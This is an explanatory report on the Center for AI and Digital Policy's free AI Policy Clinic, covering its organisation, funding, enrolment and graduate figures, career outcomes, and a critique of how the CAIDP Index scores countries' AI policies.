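# The AI Policy Clinic of the Center for AI and Digital Policy

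## What the clinic is and how a semester works

The AI Policy Clinic is a free online course in AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that societies use to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Washington, DC, offers it every spring and fall. Participants attend live classes for about three months, research the AI policies of particular countries and take a final test. Those who pass receive the CAIDP AI Policy Certificate.

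Participants learn partly by doing real work, as in the law clinics of American universities. Everyone who takes the course joins the Research Group, which does the research for the CAIDP Index, an annual report that rates countries' AI policies. Above the introductory level are an advanced course and then two working groups, whose members help draft CAIDP's statements to governments and its legal filings in the United States.

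CAIDP, which teaches the course, is also an advocacy organisation, so applicants can expect the course to reflect its views. It describes its aim as a world where technology promotes inclusion "based on fundamental rights, democratic institutions, and the rule of law", and it counts training AI policy leaders among its main activities.

### CAIDP and its people

Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer, founded CAIDP in 2020. He had led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research centre that campaigns for privacy rights, from 1994 to 2020, according to InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups published by the conservative Capital Research Center. EPIC publishes research and also takes issues to regulators and courts. It initiated the complaint behind the US Federal Trade Commission's 2011 consent order with Facebook, an enforceable settlement, according to *Marc Rotenberg*,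 his speaker's biography for Privacy Conference 2018. CAIDP has since used the same methods on AI.

Rotenberg left EPIC in April 2020. In *Statement from Anita Allen, Chair of the Board of EPIC*, Allen (2020) praised his record and said the time had come for new leadership. According to the Benton Institute's *Employees say Marc Rotenberg put their health at risk*, some employees had already criticised him for working alongside them when he should have been in quarantine with suspected Covid-19, and he acknowledged the mistake.

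On 1 July 2020 the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020), a Boston think tank chaired by the former Massachusetts governor, announced that Rotenberg would launch the centre there and assess countries' AI practices. The first assessment appeared that December and covered 30 countries and government organisations, according to the centre's review of the year, the Michael Dukakis Institute's *CAIDP*. The course came later and grew out of this work. CAIDP calls its certificate programme "an outgrowth of the work of the Research Group", and the first clinic had only a handful of participants.

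CAIDP became a separate corporation in 2021. On 20 December of that year it received 501(c)(3) status, which exempts a US charity from income tax and lets its donors deduct their gifts.

Rotenberg is executive director. Merve Hickok is president and policy director and also directs the Policy Group, according to CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group*. Grace Thomson directs the AI Policy Clinic, and five teaching fellows manage it day to day. The CAIDP board has 14 members, including Rotenberg, Hickok, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Anu Bradford.

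### Who pays for it

Participants pay nothing. UMass (2025), the public university of Massachusetts, told its students that philanthropic funders and other sources cover the cost. CAIDP's tax return for 2024 supports this. Siviq, a website that republishes the filings of American non-profits, shows revenue of $924,220, made up of $900,260 in contributions and grants and $23,960 in investment income, with no income from fees.

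CAIDP's named donors include the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Omidyar Network, the Minderoo Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, and individuals such as the security technologist Bruce Schneier. No AI company is on the list, but two donors are anonymous and the list does not include amounts.

The clinic's cost is harder to establish. In its 2024 return, CAIDP reported spending $140,406 on the clinic, the same amount on the index and the same on advice to governments. Together with $52,604 for a new office in Brussels, these sums make up the entire programme budget of $473,822. CAIDP evidently split its shared costs equally among the three programmes, so the $140,406 is a poor guide to what a semester costs. The $32,179 spent on instructors and $120,780 on fellowships give a better sense of scale, though CAIDP did not assign either amount to a particular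 programme. Hickok earned $79,000 and Rotenberg $76,500.

The whole organisation spent $552,163 that year and ended it with net assets of $803,173, enough to cover about 17 months of spending at the same rate. That is a reasonable reserve for a small charity, but the course still needs continued donations to stay free.

### What a rights-based approach asks for

CAIDP teaches AI governance from the standpoint of human rights and democratic values. This means starting with the person affected by a decision and asking what nobody may do to that person, however useful the system is to its owner.

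In August 2020, for example, the British government withdrew an algorithm for grading school pupils after widespread protest, a case included in CAIDP's review of that year. Researchers had found that the algorithm's scores favoured pupils at elite schools and marked down high performers at weaker ones. A purely technical response would be to make the algorithm more accurate. Someone taking the rights-based view would also say that the government should have assessed the effect on pupils' rights before using the system. They would want pupils to be able to learn how their grades were decided, contest them, and have a person make the decision. If the system discriminated unlawfully, they would want the government not to use it, even if it graded most pupils correctly.

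Two of these demands appear in the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 set of principles that Rotenberg helped to draft. As InfluenceWatch summarises them, people have a right to have a human make decisions about them, and AI systems must not reflect unfair bias or make impermissible discriminatory decisions. The democratic half of the approach concerns institutions more than individuals. It covers whether the public has a say in the rules, whether government discloses the AI systems it uses, and whether courts and regulators can stop those systems.

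The main rival is the risk-based approach, in which a law sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and sets stricter duties for the more dangerous ones. The digital-rights group Access Now drew the contrast in October 2020, when it resigned from the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and civil society together. The Michael Dukakis Institute reported that Access Now wanted "human rights impact assessments and red lines" instead of an approach based on ethics, risk or sandboxes (schemes that let companies try out products under supervision, often with looser rules). A red line is an outright ban that applies regardless of any benefits.

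In practice the two approaches overlap. Rights conflict, and human-rights courts regularly weigh an intrusion against its purpose, so protecting rights also involves some balancing. The EU's AI law bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk.

That law is one of four texts at the centre of the course:

- The OECD AI Principles (2019) are voluntary standards from a club of mostly wealthy democracies, and the G20 based its own AI guidelines on them the same year.
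- The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) is also voluntary, but has a far wider membership behind it and extends to subjects such as education, culture and the environment.
- The EU AI Act (2024) is binding law in the European Union; it prohibits some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk.
- The AI Treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which CAIDP describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It opened for signature in September 2024 and binds only the countries that ratify it.

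CAIDP's syllabus page also lists the Universal Guidelines, a 2024 United Nations resolution and the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The teaching seems more current than that page. UMass listed US executive orders, California's AI laws and the African Union's AI initiative among the topics for Spring 2026.

### The Fall 2026 semester

Applications for Fall 2026 were open from 16 March to 15 May 2026, according to CAIDP. The previous semester's form asked for a CV, one reference, a statement of interest of 100 to 200 words, and up to two publications and two projects on AI policy, human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. It also asked which of ten AI policy frameworks the applicant already knew. Undergraduates may apply, but these questions favour people who have already done some work in the field. A committee chooses among many more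 applicants than there are places. CAIDP particularly encourages applications from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa.

Classes ran from early September to Friday 27 November 2026. The exact first day is uncertain because the clinic's page still has material from earlier semesters, including a heading for Spring 2025. The clinic meets on Mondays and Fridays, but two of the September dates on the page, the 3rd and the 6th, fell on a Thursday and a Sunday that year. The first Monday, 7 September, was a public holiday in the United States. The semester had 12 teaching weeks, counting from that week. At about six hours a week, the course takes about 72 hours, or roughly nine full working days over three months.

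Each Monday an instructor introduces a topic to the whole class and sets an assignment. On Friday participants go over their work in small groups, each under a team leader from the advanced course. The topics are the history of AI, issues and institutions, regulation and policy frameworks, and research methods. Participants also learn to spot when a government or international body is inviting public comment on a proposal. During the semester they work in country teams on the next edition of the index, and each presents an assessment of a country's policies.

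The clinic runs entirely online, through Zoom, Slack and the teaching platform Moodle, but at fixed hours. The Friday groups meet at 10:00 Eastern Time, which in September is 17:00 in Nairobi and 21:00 in Jakarta. Both times move an hour later when American clocks go back in November. Some of the people CAIDP most wants to attract therefore have to take part late in the evening.

To earn the certificate, participants must attend at least 70 per cent of the live classes, complete the research and the country presentation, and score at least 70 per cent in the final exam, or 35 of 50 questions. The attendance and exam requirements are modest, and meeting them shows that someone turned up and learned the material. The research is a better test of skill, but advanced participants do part of the marking, and they may have finished the introductory course only a semester earlier. The certificate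 is CAIDP's own award and carries no academic credit, although a participant's university may grant some.

The application deadline for Spring 2026 was 1 December 2025, and classes began on 19 January 2026. A search in early December 2026, after the equivalent deadline had passed, found no call for Spring 2027.

### The levels above the introductory course

CAIDP and its application form together give these conditions for each level:

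| Level | Who may enter | Regular commitments | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Clinic | Anyone whom the selection committee admits | Monday class, Friday small group, weekly assignment; about six hours a week | 70% attendance, 70% in the final exam, research and a country presentation |
| AI Policy Clinic (Advanced) | Holders of the AI Policy Certificate | Friday at 10:00 with their own team and at 11:00 in the advanced class; Monday's material in their own time | 70% attendance at classes and team sessions, 70% in a final exam, presentations and team leadership |
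| Policy Group | Holders of the advanced certificate; CAIDP's advisers and its network of academic experts | Joint meeting on Monday at 9:00; assignments with changing deadlines | Active participation, punctual work, finding new opportunities for CAIDP |
| Legal Group | US law students and recent law graduates who score 90% or more in the introductory and advanced tests | The same as for the Policy Group | The same as for the Policy Group |

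The advanced course mainly gives its members practice in running a team, which a lecture course would not. They lead the Friday sessions, mentor newcomers, assess their work and coordinate the country reports for the index. They do a good deal of teaching and editing unpaid, which helps explain how CAIDP, with four employees on its 2024 return, can run a course for hundreds of people.

The Policy Group and the Legal Group focus more on work than on study. The Policy Group is responsible for monitoring developments in AI policy and preparing CAIDP's policy statements. In Spring 2026 it had seven teams, most assigned to a particular institution or forum such as the Council of Europe, the European Union, the OECD or the G7 and G20. CAIDP also awards a certificate for the Policy Group, based on monitoring and advisory work. The Legal Group handles amicus briefs, which are arguments that outside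 parties submit to a court, and requests for government records.

A newcomer without an academic or advisory tie to CAIDP needs two semesters to qualify for the Policy Group, which prepares CAIDP's official statements. Someone who starts in Fall 2026 could join in Fall 2027 at the earliest. Most people with only the introductory certificate will therefore have studied policy comments and contributed to the index without having been in the Policy Group.

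### The Statement of Professional Ethics

Candidates for the certificate must also sign a Statement of Professional Ethics for AI Policy. CAIDP calls it the first code of professional ethics for the field and says it is meant to commit people who advise on AI policy to a high level of professional conduct. The full text does not appear to be public, which is odd for a professional code, so CAIDP's short summary is the only guide to what signatories promise.

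Going by that summary, the Statement covers more than conduct. It includes claims that AI systems affect other people's rights and opportunities, that they may pose a risk to public safety, and that bias is a continuing problem. It also includes a duty to "ensure that AI systems are fair, accountable, and transparent". Codes of conduct for advisers usually deal with matters such as honesty, competence and conflicts of interest. Most policy advisers do not build AI systems, so they could act on a duty to make them fair mainly by recommending rules and practices. To that extent, the signatory accepts a position on policy.

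It is a very broad position. The OECD Principles contain similar aims, and governments with different ideas about regulation have endorsed them. A person who prefers light regulation could probably sign sincerely, but someone who accepts an opaque medical system if it is highly accurate might hesitate over "transparent". The summary does not oblige a signatory to support CAIDP's particular campaigns, such as its call for a ban on facial surveillance. However, it includes "other obligations" without listing them, so the full text may require more.

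Applicants make a separate promise that covers only their conduct. On the Spring 2026 form, they agreed to treat one another with dignity, listen attentively and value diverse perspectives, and CAIDP reserved the right to remove anyone who did not. CAIDP's summary of the ethics statement mentions no penalty for breaking it and no procedure for deciding whether a certificate holder has done so.

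## How many people the clinic has trained and what is known of them afterwards

According to CAIDP, 1,407 people had completed the introductory course by January 2026. CAIDP gives a running total for each January and July, so the difference between consecutive totals is the number of people who finished in that half-year.

| Date | Graduates to date | New graduates since the last date | Acceptance rate |
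|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 5 | – | 100% |
| January 2022 | 33 | 28 | 100% |
| July 2022 | 83 | 50 | 93% |
| January 2023 | 207 | 124 | 89% |
| July 2023 | 333 | 126 | 91% |
| January 2024 | 523 | 190 | 63% |
| July 2024 | 720 | 197 | 29% |
| January 2025 | 958 | 238 | 36% |
| July 2025 | 1,171 | 213 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 1,407 | 236 | not given |

The clinic grew quickly until the end of 2024 and has stayed about the same size since. Nearly half of its graduates finished in the last three half-years in the table.

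Teaching capacity is a more likely cause of the levelling off than a shortage of applicants, since every small group needs a team leader from the advanced course. In an undated note, CAIDP mentioned more than 600 applicants for its next clinic. By October 2025 UMass was telling its students that the programme had received over 1,500 applications for 400 places, an acceptance rate of no more than 27 per cent. That is slightly below CAIDP's own rates, though UMass did not say which semester it meant.

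CAIDP's *Graduates in their own words* reports that "over 300 participants" graduated from the clinics in spring 2026. That figure covers all levels, while the 236 in the table covers only the introductory course. The total for all levels in the previous half-year was 294 (236 from the introductory course, 39 from the advanced course and 19 from the Policy Group), so the spring class was about as large. If the mix was similar too, around 1,650 people had finished the introductory course by the summer. CAIDP set the Fall 2026 graduation for 30 November, but a search in early December found no count from it.

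CAIDP also reports that participants have come from 130 countries, up from 61 in January 2023. One participant is enough to add a country, so the total does not show how evenly participants are distributed among countries. The table has no regional breakdown, so it does not show how many participants come from the regions CAIDP most wants to reach.

### How many go further

By January 2026, 232 people had completed the advanced course, about 16 per cent of the introductory total, and 69 had graduated from the Policy Group, about 5 per cent.

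The 232 advanced graduates are about 20 per cent of the people who had finished the introductory course by July 2025. The 69 from the Policy Group are about 7 per cent of those who had finished it by January 2025, a year earlier. Both percentages slightly understate how many graduates go further, because the most recent ones had not had time to do so. The second is also rougher, since CAIDP's advisers and academic experts can join the Policy Group without taking the courses.

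Some of the other 80 per cent may have wanted to continue, but CAIDP needs only as many advanced participants as it has small groups for them to lead. It listed 53 team leaders for Spring 2026. The number who wanted to continue and could not is impossible to determine without knowing how many graduates applied for the advanced course.

### Why there is no completion rate

All these figures come from CAIDP. It credits an older copy of the table to its report on GuideStar, a directory where American charities publish information about themselves. CAIDP holds a 2026 Platinum Seal of Transparency from Candid, the organisation behind GuideStar. Candid awards the seal to charities for disclosing information, without auditing training results.

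The one outside check on CAIDP's figures is modest. In 2023 NCCU School of Law, in North Carolina, announced that two of its students would join "over 100 group members" in the Spring 2023 clinic. That fits the 126 new graduates in CAIDP's table for that half-year, although the law school probably got its number from CAIDP.

The most useful missing figure is the share of participants who finish. CAIDP's table doesn't make clear how many people took the course, which is needed to calculate that share. Everyone on the course joins the Research Group, but the older copy of the table labels the row for Research Group participants as cumulative, the newer copy labels it as active, and neither label fits the numbers.

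The row cannot be a running total of everyone who has joined. Between January 2024 and January 2025 it rose by 193, from 1,141 to 1,334, while 435 people graduated, and more people cannot finish a course than start it year after year. Over the next year the row rose by 448 and the number of graduates by 449, which on that reading would mean that nobody dropped out. The row cannot be a count of current participants either, because it stood at 1,782 in January 2026, more than four times the number of places that UMass reported.

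To give a completion rate, CAIDP would have to publish how many people started in a given semester and how many of them earned the certificate. It would also have to define starting, because many people accept a place on a free course and never attend, and counting them would make the rate much lower. CAIDP does publish a matriculation rate, which normally means the share of admitted applicants who enrol. It has ranged from 63 to 85 per cent, and the latest figure in the older table is 73 per cent.

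These numbers allow only a rough estimate of the completion rate. If all 400 places were filled and 236 people graduated, 59 per cent finished. If CAIDP made 400 offers and 73 per cent of those people enrolled, 292 started and 81 per cent finished. Either rate would be respectable for a free online course with a weekly assignment, but the range is too wide for an applicant to rely on.

### What graduates say

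Published comments from graduates are warm and fairly general. In comments CAIDP selected from the Spring 2026 class, Olanrewaju Matilukuro called being a named researcher on the 2027 index "both an honor and a privilege". Juliana Candido wrote that the course had helped strengthen her research skills. Polona Picman Stefancic, who graduated with distinction, valued the chance "to work alongside researchers, policymakers, and practitioners from around the world".

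These comments suggest that participants like the published credit, the research practice and each other's company, but they are poor evidence of how satisfied the whole class was. On its *Kudos* page, CAIDP thanks participants for the "kind words" they have posted online, so the page is a collection of praise rather than a sample of opinion. People announcing a new certificate also have a reason to speak well of it, and they wrote at graduation, too early to know whether the course would help them at work.

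Longer accounts are scarce. *AI Policy Research That Matters* (Gesikowski, 2023) reviews the Fall 2023 course for people deciding whether to apply. Gesikowski joined to broaden his understanding of AI policy, when some experts worried about humanity's long-term future and others wanted immediate rules for systems already affecting millions of people. He earned the certificate, and his title suggests that he thought the research worthwhile. His review is independent in that he published it himself, outside CAIDP's website. But he took the course three years ago, before the EU adopted its AI Act and the AI Treaty opened for signature, so the review is now mostly of historical interest.

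University recommendations may also come from people close to the organisation. The UMass notice included a strong endorsement from Carolina Rossini, a professor of practice there who, according to the notice, had been involved with CAIDP since it began.

Searches for participants' accounts found none that were critical or mixed. This is mildly reassuring, because a badly run course with 1,400 graduates would probably have drawn some public complaints. But people who drop out of a free course seldom write about it, and graduates who hope to work with CAIDP again have little reason to criticise it publicly. An account from someone who left halfway through would be the most useful to a prospective applicant.

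### Where graduates work

The clearest career path for the clinic's graduates is into CAIDP itself. Christabel Randolph, who holds the advanced certificate, is now CAIDP's associate director and coordinator of its Legal Group. Three of the five teaching fellows in Spring 2026, Varsha Sewlal, Candice Alder and Marcela Campos Jabôr, also hold CAIDP certificates. Sathiyaseelan Janani, a law lecturer in Colombo, took the introductory course in Spring 2025, led a team that autumn and was in the Policy Group by the following spring, which is as fast as the rules allow. The clinic's contribution is easy to see in these cases because CAIDP recruits from the people it has trained.

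Some participants have also taken positions elsewhere. Evelina Ayrapetyan received her AI policy training at CAIDP and later became a security fellow of the Truman National Security Project, according to CAIDP's *Fall 2024 Research Group*. Lyantoniette Chua earned both certificates with distinction, taught on the course and then coordinated the Policy Group. She has since founded The Ambit, an organisation with a chapter in the Philippines.

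Many other participants already had established careers. The Spring 2026 team leaders, all of whom had passed the introductory course, included:

- Chazara Clark-Smith, who leads AI strategy and governance for the chief information officer of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority.
- Kollin Napier, who directs Mississippi's state AI network and has testified before the US Congress.
- Agustina Brizio, a former undersecretary of information technologies in Argentina.
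- Kyla Williams Tate, the first director of digital equity for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.
- Matteo Mastracci, a legal and policy officer at the Italian education ministry.

At least a dozen of the 53 team leaders were lawyers. The Policy Group members listed in CAIDP's *Fall 2025 Research Group* also include professionals, such as an associate at the law firm Linklaters, a data scientist who had spent over a decade at the World Health Organization, and a researcher with 20 years' experience in machine learning and innovation policy.

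CAIDP wrote or published all these biographies, and they cover people who stayed involved. The large majority of graduates took one course and left, and there is no comparable record of what they did next. The biographies rarely give dates for both the certificate and the job, so it is often impossible to tell which came first.

### Separating the course from the people it selects

Even a full list of graduates' jobs would not show what the clinic had done for them. Randolph, for example, was already an advocate of the Supreme Court of Bangladesh. She had worked with multinational companies and the World Health Organization, and had a master's degree in technology law from Georgetown, where Rotenberg teaches. With that background, she had good prospects in AI policy even without a CAIDP certificate.

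Ren Bin Lee Dixon is a harder case because she did change careers, moving into AI policy after more than 15 years in the fashion industry. She now coordinates CAIDP's Policy Group and has published on AI incidents with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown. But she also took a two-year, full-time master's degree in public policy with a concentration in AI, which would be enough to explain the change on its own.

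Selection makes the group more likely to succeed at every step, whatever the teaching is like. People who apply to the clinic are already interested in AI policy. The committee then chooses among them using CAIDP's form, which asks for a CV and links to earlier policy work. Those who finish are likely to be the more motivated, and those who continue to the advanced course more motivated still.

The number of graduates working in AI policy can greatly overstate the course's effect. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 people graduate and 65 of them are working in AI policy two years later. If 60 of those 65 would have been doing so anyway, the course made the difference for five.

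Selection bias has probably become a bigger problem as the clinic has grown more popular. Until mid-2023 CAIDP accepted about nine in ten applicants, so its committee had little influence on who took part. CAIDP now rejects about two in three. If recent graduates turn out to have better careers than early ones, stricter admissions alone could explain the difference.

The course may still have an effect, and a few participants say it did. Hande Ulker Pehlivan, a lawyer in Istanbul's pharmaceutical industry, says in her biography that the programme "played a key role in shaping her AI policy perspective". If the clinic works for officials like Clark-Smith and Mastracci, it changes how they do their current jobs. They might, for example, ask for an impact assessment before their agencies buy an AI system. That could matter more than a student's first job in the field, but it wouldn't show up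 in a list of job titles.

Searches for CAIDP's annual report, tax filings and charity profiles turned up no outcome survey or outside evaluation of the clinic. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, gives CAIDP full marks for its financial statements and none for its records retention policy, but neither score measures how well CAIDP teaches.

Similar programmes publish a little more. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, includes a score of 9.6 for how likely participants were to recommend its training. This measures satisfaction, which CAIDP could also easily measure. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, by the founder of a group at George Washington University, is more useful because it compares what students did with what they would have done without the group. The founder thinks the group made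 a career in AI policy "substantially more likely" for several of its members, though this is only an organiser's impression.

CAIDP could measure the course's effect better than this, because it has far more applicants than places. It could ask the people it only just admitted and the people it only just rejected what work they were doing a year or two later. The two groups should be much alike apart from the course, and choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison fairer still. The comparison should include everyone admitted, even those who dropped out, because people who finish the course may differ from those who don't.

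Such a study would be cheap, but with 100 people in each group, it would be likely to detect a difference in the share working in AI policy only if that difference were around 20 percentage points or more. A part-time course of about 72 hours may well have a smaller effect, so CAIDP would need to combine data from several semesters. It would also need replies from the people it had rejected, who have the least reason to answer.

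## The country index that participants help to write

The research participants do each semester goes into the CAIDP Index, which scores countries on 12 metrics and sorts them into five tiers by how closely their AI policies match democratic values. The index excludes the usual measures of national strength in AI, such as patents, scientific publications and investment, so a country can lead the world in building AI and still score badly.

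Rotenberg started the index with an older survey in mind, *Privacy and Human Rights*, an annual review of privacy practices around the world. He describes it in the preface to the index's first edition, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020). The survey began as a couple of dozen stapled pages and had grown to more than 1,100 by 2006. It developed ratings and rankings over time, while the CAIDP Index has had them from the start.

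### From coursework to published report

Country teams use public sources to write a report on each country in the index, and an editor assembles the reports into one volume. April Yoder, a historian at the University of New Haven, edited the 2025 and 2026 editions. Most teams probably update a report that earlier participants wrote, because the index now adds few countries. The total stayed at 80 in 2025 and rose by ten in 2026.

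The 2026 edition fills three volumes. It has 1,739 pages and 8,546 footnotes, according to *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk in Toronto. That is about 19 pages and 95 footnotes per country, or slightly less without the introductory chapters. The last four editions all came out in April, so people who take the fall course probably wait about four months after their last class to see their work in print.

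The table combines the history in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) with Rotenberg's figures and the clinic's graduation totals.

| Published | Year covered | Countries | Contributors | Clinic graduates by that January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2020 | 30 | over 20 | – |
| February 2022 | 2021 | 50 | over 100 | 33 |
| April 2023 | 2022 | 75 | over 200 | 207 |
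| April 2024 | 2023 | 80 | over 500 | 523 |
| April 2025 | 2024 | 80 | over 1,000 | 958 |
| April 2026 | 2025 | 90 | 1,483 | 1,407 |

Until 2025 CAIDP named each edition after the year it covered, so the "2022" index came out in April 2023 and the series seems to skip 2024. CAIDP now dates the first edition to 2021, but Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index* (2020) announced its release on 30 November 2020.

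Since 2023, CAIDP's contributor count has stayed close to the running total of people who have completed the introductory course, which suggests that it includes everyone who has ever contributed. About 450 people, or five for each country, finished the course in the year before the 2026 edition, and that figure is probably a better guide to how many participants worked on that edition.

### How CAIDP checks the drafts

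CAIDP has described its checking most fully for the first edition. A research team of 23, including several established academics, reviewed draft country reports together at weekly meetings. Outside experts then commented, among them the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf. Not all the reviewers were wholly detached, since some were staff of Article 19 and BEUC, two campaigning groups whose work the report praised.

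Once the index had grown to 90 countries and hundreds of participants, everybody could hardly read everything. Outside reviewers still commented on the edition published in 2023. According to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023), several wanted human rights treated in more detail, and some called for more on immigration and criminal justice. CAIDP promised to cover these subjects in the next edition.

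For the 2025 edition, CAIDP names the editor and invites readers to send corrections, but its page for that edition describes no procedure for checking the country reports. The footnotes offer some protection, since readers can look up the source of a statement they doubt. The scores are harder to check, because two people can read the same law and disagree about whether a country has "implemented" a principle.

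### The 12 metrics and how the scoring works

Rotenberg's slides list the metrics for 2026, though not carefully. Public participation appears as both the fifth and the eighth metric, which leaves only 11 different ones:

- Four are about endorsement. They cover the OECD AI Principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the AI Treaty, and guidance on AI and privacy.
- Three are about implementation, meaning whether the country has put the OECD Principles, the Universal Declaration and the UNESCO Recommendation into practice.
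- Four are about institutions and procedures: whether the public can take part in making AI policy, whether policy documents are accessible, whether an independent agency oversees AI, and whether there is algorithmic transparency, which broadly means that people can find out how an automated system reached a decision about them.

The privacy guidance has come from the Global Privacy Assembly, the international conference of data protection authorities. CAIDP added the Assembly's resolution on facial recognition to this metric in the edition published in 2023 and its resolution on generative AI a year later.

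Countries receive a Yes, Partially or No on each metric, as the interactive map in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* shows. In the second edition, South Korea scored 11 points, with full marks on ten metrics and partial marks on two, according to Kim's *South Korea, the Country That Best Harmonizes Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*. A Yes is therefore worth one point and a Partially half a point, and the maximum is 12.

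CAIDP then groups the countries into tiers. In the first edition, totals ran from 2.5 for Kazakhstan to 10.5 for Germany (Rotenberg, 2021, *Digital Humanism Lecture*). Germany was in Tier I and South Korea, with 8.5, was in Tier II, so the cut-off was somewhere between their scores. Rotenberg's 2026 slides give no cut-offs, but they add the condition that countries which exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I. If CAIDP applies this condition strictly, public participation is a requirement for the top tier as well as a source of points.

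Every metric has the same weight. A country can score as much for signing the AI Treaty as for setting up an independent agency to oversee AI, which takes legislation, staff and a budget.

### The United States as an example

The results for six countries in three editions show how much the tiers have moved:

| Country | First edition (2020) | Second edition (February 2022) | Sixth edition (April 2026) |
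|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | II | I | I |
| France | II | II | II |
| Germany | I | I | II |
| Japan | II | II | I |
| South Korea | II | I | II |
| United States | III | III | III |

The United States started in Tier III. In 2021 Rotenberg attributed this to an opaque policy process and the lack of a privacy law. The country was still in the third tier in the next edition, although the announcement in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2022) credited it with opening up the process and embracing "democratic values". It must have risen later, because Rotenberg describes it as having "fallen to Tier III" in 2026.

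Rotenberg attributes the downgrade mostly to the Trump administration's reversal of earlier policies. The administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, withdrew from 66 international organisations, ended AI safety research programmes at federal agencies and rolled back requirements for accountability and transparency. It also stopped engaging with the AI Treaty.

Weaker transparency requirements could lower the country's mark for algorithmic transparency, and revoking the executive order could lower its mark for implementing the OECD Principles. But none of the metrics covers membership of international organisations or spending on safety research. Rotenberg's slides give the country's tier but not the 12 marks behind it, so they do not show which of these decisions lowered its score.

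The endorsement metrics are especially hard to apply to the United States. It endorsed the OECD Principles in 2019 and signed the AI Treaty in 2024, and Rotenberg still counts it among the treaty's 45 signatories. On a literal reading, it should keep credit for both, even though he thinks its government has "effectively abandoned its commitments".

State governments may have kept the American score from falling further, Whitford (2026) suggests in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, a comment for MLex, a news service that covers regulation. This is plausible for a metric such as algorithmic transparency, since a state can pass its own law on it. But differences between states also make the country hard for CAIDP to score. If people have a right in one state but not in the next, a researcher could defend any of the three marks for the country as a whole.

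### What endorsements miss

"Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much," Rotenberg wrote in the first edition. The index therefore has separate metrics for the two, but a country can still gain a good deal from endorsements, which four of the 11 identifiable metrics reward.

Japan and South Korea show how this can affect the result. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human-rights impact assessments for high-impact AI systems and sets transparency rules for AI-generated content. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks developers to adopt governance frameworks but has no hard sanctions for those who don't. Yet Japan stayed in Tier I in 2026 while South Korea dropped to Tier II. Hong (2026) writes in the newspaper column *Two Roads to the Top* that one significant reason was that Japan had signed the AI Treaty.

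Hong sees South Korea's drop as a sign that countries must move from commitments to implementation. This lesson is odd because South Korea had just brought a comprehensive law into force, while Japan's advantage came partly from a signature. CAIDP could fairly answer that a new law proves little until it is enforced, and Hong notes that independent oversight in practice also counts in the index. The column is also wrong that South Korea had never been in the second tier before. It was there in the first edition.

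A country can also drop in the index because the metrics have changed. The early editions predate the AI Treaty, so endorsing it could not have counted in them. CAIDP made implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation a key metric in the edition published in 2023. A drop of one tier over several years may therefore be due as much to a new metric as to a worse policy.

The implementation metrics also have problems. For the edition published in 2023, CAIDP based the score for implementing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that classes countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. This makes scoring more consistent, since one outside body judges every country. But Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties in general, so a free country could get full marks even if the clinic's participants found that its police misuse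 facial recognition.

In the same edition, CAIDP gave Canada, France, Japan and South Korea top scores for implementing the OECD Principles because they had been "central to the development and implementation" of the framework. Helping to write principles is weak evidence that a government follows them at home. Three of the four countries also led the overall ranking that year, along with Colombia, according to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023). The scoring rule added at most one point to each of the three countries' totals, so it may not have decided their places.

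It is unclear whether either rule still applies. The changes CAIDP announced a year later in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2024) concern the UNESCO and privacy metrics, and its page for the 2025 edition mentions neither rule. The 2026 tiers do not settle the question, because France and South Korea could have a top score on one metric and still finish in Tier II.

Even progress in implementation can consist largely of paperwork. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025), which describes the 2025 edition, credits countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East with the most notable progress on the UNESCO Recommendation. It cites as evidence that these countries completed UNESCO's readiness assessment, which examines whether a country has the laws, skills and infrastructure to adopt AI ethically. Saudi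 Arabia and Cuba are among those that have completed it. The assessment can show a government what it needs to fix, but people are no better protected until the government acts on the findings.

### Scoring countries on a treaty that CAIDP supports

CAIDP campaigns for the AI Treaty and gives countries credit in its index for endorsing it. Karine Caunes, who ran the index before Yoder, was also CAIDP's lead negotiator while the Council of Europe was drafting the treaty, according to CAIDP's *Karine Caunes*. The edition published in 2023 recommended that countries "establish a comprehensive, legally binding convention for AI", and by 2026 endorsing such a convention had become one of the 12 metrics.

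Rotenberg responds to such doubts by saying that the index relies on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments". This addresses part of the problem, because treaty signatures are public record and somebody would notice if CAIDP credited a friendly country with one it never made.

But CAIDP also chooses which actions count. A government can gain credit by signing the treaty and doing little, and lose credit by staying out even if its own laws protect people well. An organisation with other priorities might have counted equally verifiable actions, such as court rulings against unlawful AI systems or fines on companies. The index is therefore better read as a measure of how far countries follow CAIDP's preferred programme than as a neutral measure of how well they protect people from harmful uses of AI. CAIDP is fairly open about this, since the report's title refers to democratic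 values and its text includes policy recommendations.

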